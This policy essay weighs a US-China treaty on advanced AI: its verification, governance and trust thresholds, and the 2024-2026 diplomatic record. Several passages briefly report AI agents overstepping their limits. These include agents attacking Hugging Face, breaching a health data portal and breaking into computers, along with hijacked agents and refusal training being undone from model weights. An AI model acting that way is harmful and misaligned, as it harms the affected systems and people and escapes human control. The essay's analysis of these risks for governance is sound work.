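No binding agreement has replaced New START. Two days after it expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks continued. Any such deal would have run out in August. By November, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026), Washington and Moscow had no arms control treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations left, only a few Cold War agreements on reducing the risk of accidents. Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year, and Moscow says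 it received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The United States did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own, according to Kommersant. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised further dialogue, but Kang reports no concrete agreement.

In two of these three cases, the United States had less reason to stay in the treaty because a country outside it had grown stronger. A US-China treaty would face the same pressure if another country approached the AI frontier.

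### Small steps, reviews and notice

Exchanging concessions in small steps addresses the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Washington could license the export of 100,000 H100-equivalent chips to China each time China opened a group of data centres to inspectors. If China stopped after the first exchange, the United States would have given away computing power equal to about a twentieth of what China held at the end of 2025.

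Fearon's work suggests when trading in small steps could succeed. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon finds that such a concession leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in one side's chances of winning. Governments can trade chips gradually because chips come in small batches. They cannot do the same with an algorithm that makes every chip ten times as productive, and they cannot take it back after disclosing it. Small steps also cannot protect a state from a betrayal that it would not survive.

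Fixed review dates would let the parties adjust the terms as technology changed. In Gan's model, each country decides at public review dates whether to continue. Reviews of an AI treaty would have to be frequent enough for the parties to strengthen inspections before the response window became too short. The consequences of a failed review matter as much as its date. New START lapsed because nobody agreed on a successor, whereas the ABM Treaty lasted until a president chose to end it. A treaty that continues unless a party gives notice is less likely to lapse through neglect, but it may preserve outdated limits.

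A long notice period for withdrawal protects the other side only against a government that leaves openly, since one planning a breakout won't announce it. Notice is still useful if inspectors stay until the period ends, because the other side can use the time to prepare to restart its own development. The period should be at least as long as those preparations take, though the naval treaty's two years would be a very long time in AI.

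### Binding the next government

Ratification shows that support for a treaty extends beyond one leader. In the United States it takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of 100 can block a treaty. Political support can also disappear before the Senate votes. President Carter signed SALT II in June 1979, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Both countries still largely kept to its limits until 1986. Ratification also does not stop a later president from leaving a treaty, as happened with the ABM Treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text linked to MIRI, notes that the 1991 START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Negotiators of an AI treaty could hardly take that long.

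Domestic law can bind a successor more firmly. If Congress wrote the treaty's limits on training into a statute, American companies would still have to obey them after a president left the treaty. Congress could also restrict withdrawal, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A president might challenge such a law in court or enforce the training limits weakly. In China, a matching statute would reassure outsiders less, because the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts. Equal legal duties would therefore give Beijing more assurance than they gave Washington, which would have to rely more on inspection.

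### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the power to do so. They discuss a policy for one country, but the same signals of restraint could support a treaty. Such signals are hard to make convincing because an aggressive government would also want to look restrained until it was strong enough to attack.

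| Kind of signal | Example | Why an aggressive government might still send it |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that is embarrassing to break | Dominance may be worth the embarrassment |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now, whatever happens later | The money is gone and no longer affects its choice |
| Instalment cost | Upkeep due later, whatever happens | It pays the same whether or not it attacks |
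| Reducible cost | A deposit that it recovers by behaving well | The deposit may be too small |

In one model, a promise restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the value of dominance. Ordinary damage to a country's reputation would rarely be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a dominant United States might no longer care what other countries thought.

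Patell and Guest would therefore combine several modest measures, including regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and giving Congress more control over secret weapons programmes and the use of force. Congress's control would depend on how the law is worded. One earlier bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a sudden strike by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition.

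Their more speculative ideas would penalise a breach or make it physically difficult. As in Plan A, the United States could keep many of its chips abroad, but here the host country would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Weapons could contain locks that prevented a first strike, or an attack could automatically shut down American military data centres. The nearest precedent for an automatic penalty is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If one party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the violator's allies could not block the sanctions. However, a false alarm could again trigger an automatic shutdown.

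These measures look inadequate if a rival is certain of American dominance and hostility, but Patell and Guest think real rivals would be much less sure. Suppose Beijing saw a 50 per cent chance that AI could give a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy China's independence. The combined risk would be 10 per cent. If Beijing considered a preventive attack 8 per cent as bad as losing its independence, it would attack. Signals that lowered the 40 per cent to 20 would cut the combined risk to 5 per cent, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile. Imperfect reassurance could therefore prevent a war, though it would be weaker support for a treaty that required Beijing to give up its own means of defence.

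### AI agents that follow treaties

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose building part of the promise into the AI systems that governments use. A treaty-following agent would obey its government's instructions except where they broke a designated treaty. Before acting, it would check its goal and planned steps against the treaty's text and refuse if it judged them unlawful. A new government therefore could not simply order such agents to cheat. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope this would also reduce the need for intrusive inspections and make promises to share the benefits of AI harder to withdraw.

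*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the underlying models are probabilistic, so the same agent may not always make the same decision. An agent that refused 99.9 per cent of forbidden requests would have a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one of 1,000 independent requests. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that attackers can hijack agents and that developers still struggle to make AI obey any fixed set of constraints.

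Even a reliable agent would leave the rival with much to check. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Inspectors would have to confirm that the agents in use were the approved ones and that no others existed, so they would still have to search for hidden chips. A lawful agent might also help design a successor without the same limits. If the commitment held, it could be dangerous in other ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that binding commitments by AI can prevent people from changing course in a crisis and make extortion easier. Treaty-following agents could eventually help governments control their own agencies, but they cannot yet replace inspectors.

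### How much trust a treaty needs

A government can join a treaty without being sure that its rival will comply. Let r be the loss from an undetected breach divided by the gain from a treaty that both sides keep, and let d be the chance of detecting a breach in time. Suppose a timely discovery leaves the injured state no worse off than an open race would have. Joining then pays if the chance that the rival will comply is at least

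(1 − d)r / [1 + (1 − d)r]

| Loss compared with gain | Trust needed without detection | With 50% detection | With 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter, as in Gan's payoffs | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| 4 times | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| 20 times | 95% | 91% | 67% |

With Gan's payoffs, a government needs little trust in its rival even without inspectors. But a government that weighs the harm of defeat at 20 times the benefit of a successful treaty needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will comply, even if inspectors catch nine breaches in ten. Existing methods may detect carefully hidden projects much less often than that.

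Inspectors can't predict what a rival's next leader will want, but they can shorten how long each side has to trust the other. If they detect breaches promptly, and a government can quickly restart the AI work it stopped under the treaty, that government has to trust its rival only for the months between a breach and the response, rather than for the decades the treaty might last. Until detection is that good, governments that fear a decisive defeat could more safely begin with limits that would do little harm if a rival secretly broke them, and tighten them as inspection improves.

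## Which states would take part and what they have agreed so far

If a treaty is to start with modest limits and tighten them later, its members have to agree on each change, which is easier when there are few of them. If a change needs every member's consent, and each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting it, it would pass 81 per cent of the time with two members, 59 per cent with five and 21 per cent with 15. Scher and colleagues favour a small decision-making group for this reason.

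If only the United States and China agreed to halt, other countries would be free to continue developing advanced AI. Scher and colleagues expect the next most advanced developer would then catch up with the two, probably within a couple of years. Companies could also move their work abroad, as Chinese companies already do when they rent chips in Southeast Asia. Other countries would therefore need to follow the treaty's rules, even if they had no vote on them.

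### Who would govern the treaty

MIRI's draft is open to every country and applies the same limits to all of them, but it gives control to an Executive Council in which the United States and China decide by consensus. The council could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development.

This arrangement is symmetric between the two council members but only partly symmetric for everyone else. A company in Brazil and a company in California would face the same ceiling on training runs, but if Washington and Beijing agreed to raise it, Brazil would have to accept the extra danger or leave the treaty. MIRI's draft gives both classes of member the same duties but different power over the rules, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives its two classes different duties. Scher and colleagues defend this difference in power as reflecting geopolitical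 reality. That explains why the two powers might accept the council, but it gives other countries little reason to think the council is fair.

*Article III* of the related draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spreads control much more widely. Its council has 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) always have seats. A conference of all treaty members elects the other ten for two-year terms, with seats distributed among the world's regions. The council decides most questions by simple majority, including whether to order a challenge inspection.

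No state has a veto under this version. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended, six could approve a new limit on training over the objections of both the United States and China. The two powers hold more than 80 per cent of the world's compute and would probably pay about two-fifths of the agency's budget, because the draft bases contributions on the UN's scale. Either power seems unlikely to accept such terms. A compromise would let a majority of the wider council order inspections but require both powers to approve any change in the limits.

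### What the United Kingdom could offer and claim

The United Kingdom would contribute more expertise than compute to a treaty. Its AI Security Institute already compares Chinese and American models, and a treaty that capped capabilities would require many such comparisons.

Britain also has experience of checking weapons without exposing their design. From 2007 it worked with Norway on ways for a country without nuclear weapons to confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. They built an instrument that measures radiation but shows only whether an object meets an agreed standard. AI inspectors need a similar way to check code and model weights. Britain has also brought the United States and China together before, at the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where both joined a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

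Beijing might still doubt that Britain was neutral. Britain is an American ally, and in February 2025 both countries declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which China signed. The institute also relies heavily on American companies for early access to their models. Chinese officials would probably want their own testers to repeat any British test whose result counted against China.

Britain's voting power would depend on the rule the negotiators chose.

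| Voting rule | Britain's share of the vote | When its vote would decide the result |
|---|---|---|
| Council of the United States and China | None | Never |
| Third member of a council that needs consensus | One third | Whenever it alone objected |
| One of 15 members, majority decides | 6.7 per cent | When the other 14 split evenly |
| Votes in proportion to compute | About 3 per cent | Never, because the United States would have a majority alone |

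In the 15-member council, the other 14 members would split evenly about 21 per cent of the time if each voted at random. Britain's permanent seat would then give it the same formal power as the United States. A veto would be much harder to justify for a country with so little compute, and France and Russia could demand one too.

Britain could contribute even without a vote. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes, such as Britain, work together to write guidelines for automated AI research and develop the technical capacity for verification. That work could start before a treaty exists.

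### Chip suppliers and countries outside the treaty

Some countries with few AI chips could do more than Britain to make a treaty work. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and South Korea is home to two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Their governments could cut off a violator's supplies or help inspectors track new chips from the factory. MIRI's draft would let the council admit states with such leverage, but Article III distributes the elected seats by region, so neither country would be guaranteed one.

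Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is the hardest case, because Beijing claims the island as part of China and would object to its signing as a state. A treaty could get round this by following the World Trade Organization, which admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". It could also bind TSMC through contracts with chip designers, though Taiwan would then have duties under the treaty but no say in it.

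Scher and colleagues propose attracting other countries with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and putting pressure on those that refuse, including through sanctions. They expect nearly all states to follow if the United States and China lead. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026), and this network could help bring other countries in. But China promised those nations equal rights to develop AI, so it would have to explain why they should now accept a limit set by two governments.

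### Agreements from 2024 to September 2026

The official record so far concerns only the United States and China. The two governments held an AI dialogue in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement did not provide for inspections or define human control.

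Official talks then lapsed for more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should resume the talks, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced written terms for a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and for a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Both the dialogue and the channel appear in the American version, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and in the Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*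 (2026) quotes the relevant passages of the fact sheet.

The texts differ mainly in terminology. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for all artificial intelligence, and reports that the two countries agreed on that term. Xinhua calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt the term itself. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", while Xinhua placed it in November.

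The difference in names would matter in a treaty. If one government used "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability and another used it for every chatbot, they would interpret a ban on developing superintelligence differently.

Xinhua also reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That could help if an AI system caused a military incident, but the text does not mention AI.

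### What the incident channel lacks

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports with each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle them.

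Specialists disagree about where to set the threshold. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A low threshold would give earlier warning but expose more of each side's weaknesses.

If both countries had the same duty to report incidents, the United States would probably file more notices than China at first. American companies run the most capable agents, and many known incidents have involved OpenAI's, including the attack on Hugging Face and a breach of a government health data portal in Australia. The press had already exposed these cases, so Washington would have given up little by telling Beijing about them. China would have to report failures that might otherwise have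 stayed secret.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side on relations with China, described his plans for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions. He also said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. He proposed no limit on what either country could build.

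Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account relayed by Global Times, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

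No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did approve a written joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought. Trump and Xi may still have agreed on AI, but the main evidence of what China promised is one American official's account.

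Those words can be read as requiring people to take part in every military decision made by AI, which would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, or only in major actions, which would not. Bessent later described the understanding as a ban on launching a major military operation without a person involved, which is the narrower rule. It would leave room for the Autonomous Warfare Command that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced in September, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

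Both rules would be hard to verify. An officer who had to approve 600 machine-chosen targets an hour would have six seconds for each, and a foreign government could not tell this from a careful review. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions are left to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than their opponents, and a human check works against that aim.

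The Lima statement of 2024 was much narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. Turning the Shenzhen understanding into a similar joint text would be a modest next step. Trump and Xi could do this at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expects them to meet again.

### Both governments' resistance to slowing down

The American government has repeatedly rejected slowing AI development. After the September summit, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global regulation in Shenzhen, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent announced the military understanding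 in an interview in which he also said that the United States must stay ahead in the AI race.

Trump has left some room for smaller measures. Frudd reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also reports that he said both leaders wanted regulation. Rules for testing or military use might meet his condition, but a freeze on training almost certainly would not, because so much of the American stock market's value rests on AI.

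Beijing sounds more favourable to international rules, but in its statements on the dialogue it has not offered to slow down either. In May its foreign ministry said the purpose of cooperation was to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Xi's call for human control is compatible with building more capable systems as fast as possible. China's objection to American chip restrictions also suggests that it does not want to slow down, since it wants more compute than it can now obtain.

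Pressure for a pause comes mainly from outside the two governments. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. VOA reports that in November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither appeal binds the administration, which conducts the talks with China.

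### The record measured against a treaty

The agreements so far fall well short of a treaty of the kind MIRI or the AI Futures Project proposes.

| Part of a treaty | What existed by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on training, chips or research | None |
| Duty to declare chips and data centres | None |
| Limits on military use | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the reported oral understanding |
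| Warning of incidents | An agreement to create a channel, with no published threshold |
| Exchange of testing methods | An American expectation |
| Inspection | None |
| Joint decisions | A dialogue with no published power to decide anything |
| Response to a breach | None |

These steps are symmetric because each side has promised the same things. This was easy to arrange because the promises do not restrict either side's chips or models. The two sides would start arguing over ratios, ceilings and inspection rights only when they negotiated their first real limit.

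Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, said that September's results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA. He argued that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. The Cold War precedent is slightly more hopeful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, though they did not limit their missile launchers until 1972.

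### Using the dialogue to prepare verification

IFP proposes that the two governments use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants the United States to set up a consortium of government and industry to build prototype verification tools, shared hardware for testing them and a fully verifiable data centre.

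The tools would support conditional pacing. The parties would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to shift computing power and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. The conditional treaty proposed in the South China Morning Post has a similar structure, but IFP's version would allow AI to advance faster than it does today. That makes it easier to reconcile with Trump's position, though people who want a halt would find it inadequate.

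IFP deliberately chose measures that would be worth having even if automated research proved harmless. An American government could therefore adopt them without accepting the case for a treaty. It could also adopt them and never pursue a treaty, since better verification tools would help it enforce its own export controls.

China might see the proposal less favourably. IFP wants the United States to tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment at the same time, to extend the American lead. China has already objected to the latest controls and would have reason to distrust a verification system that only American engineers had designed. Joint tests on a small, non-sensitive cluster would address that distrust better than a finished American product, and would not require either side to open a frontier laboratory.

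The dialogue would have to start this work soon. If the two governments began now and verification took five years to develop, as Harack and colleagues estimated, it would not be ready until late 2031. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028.
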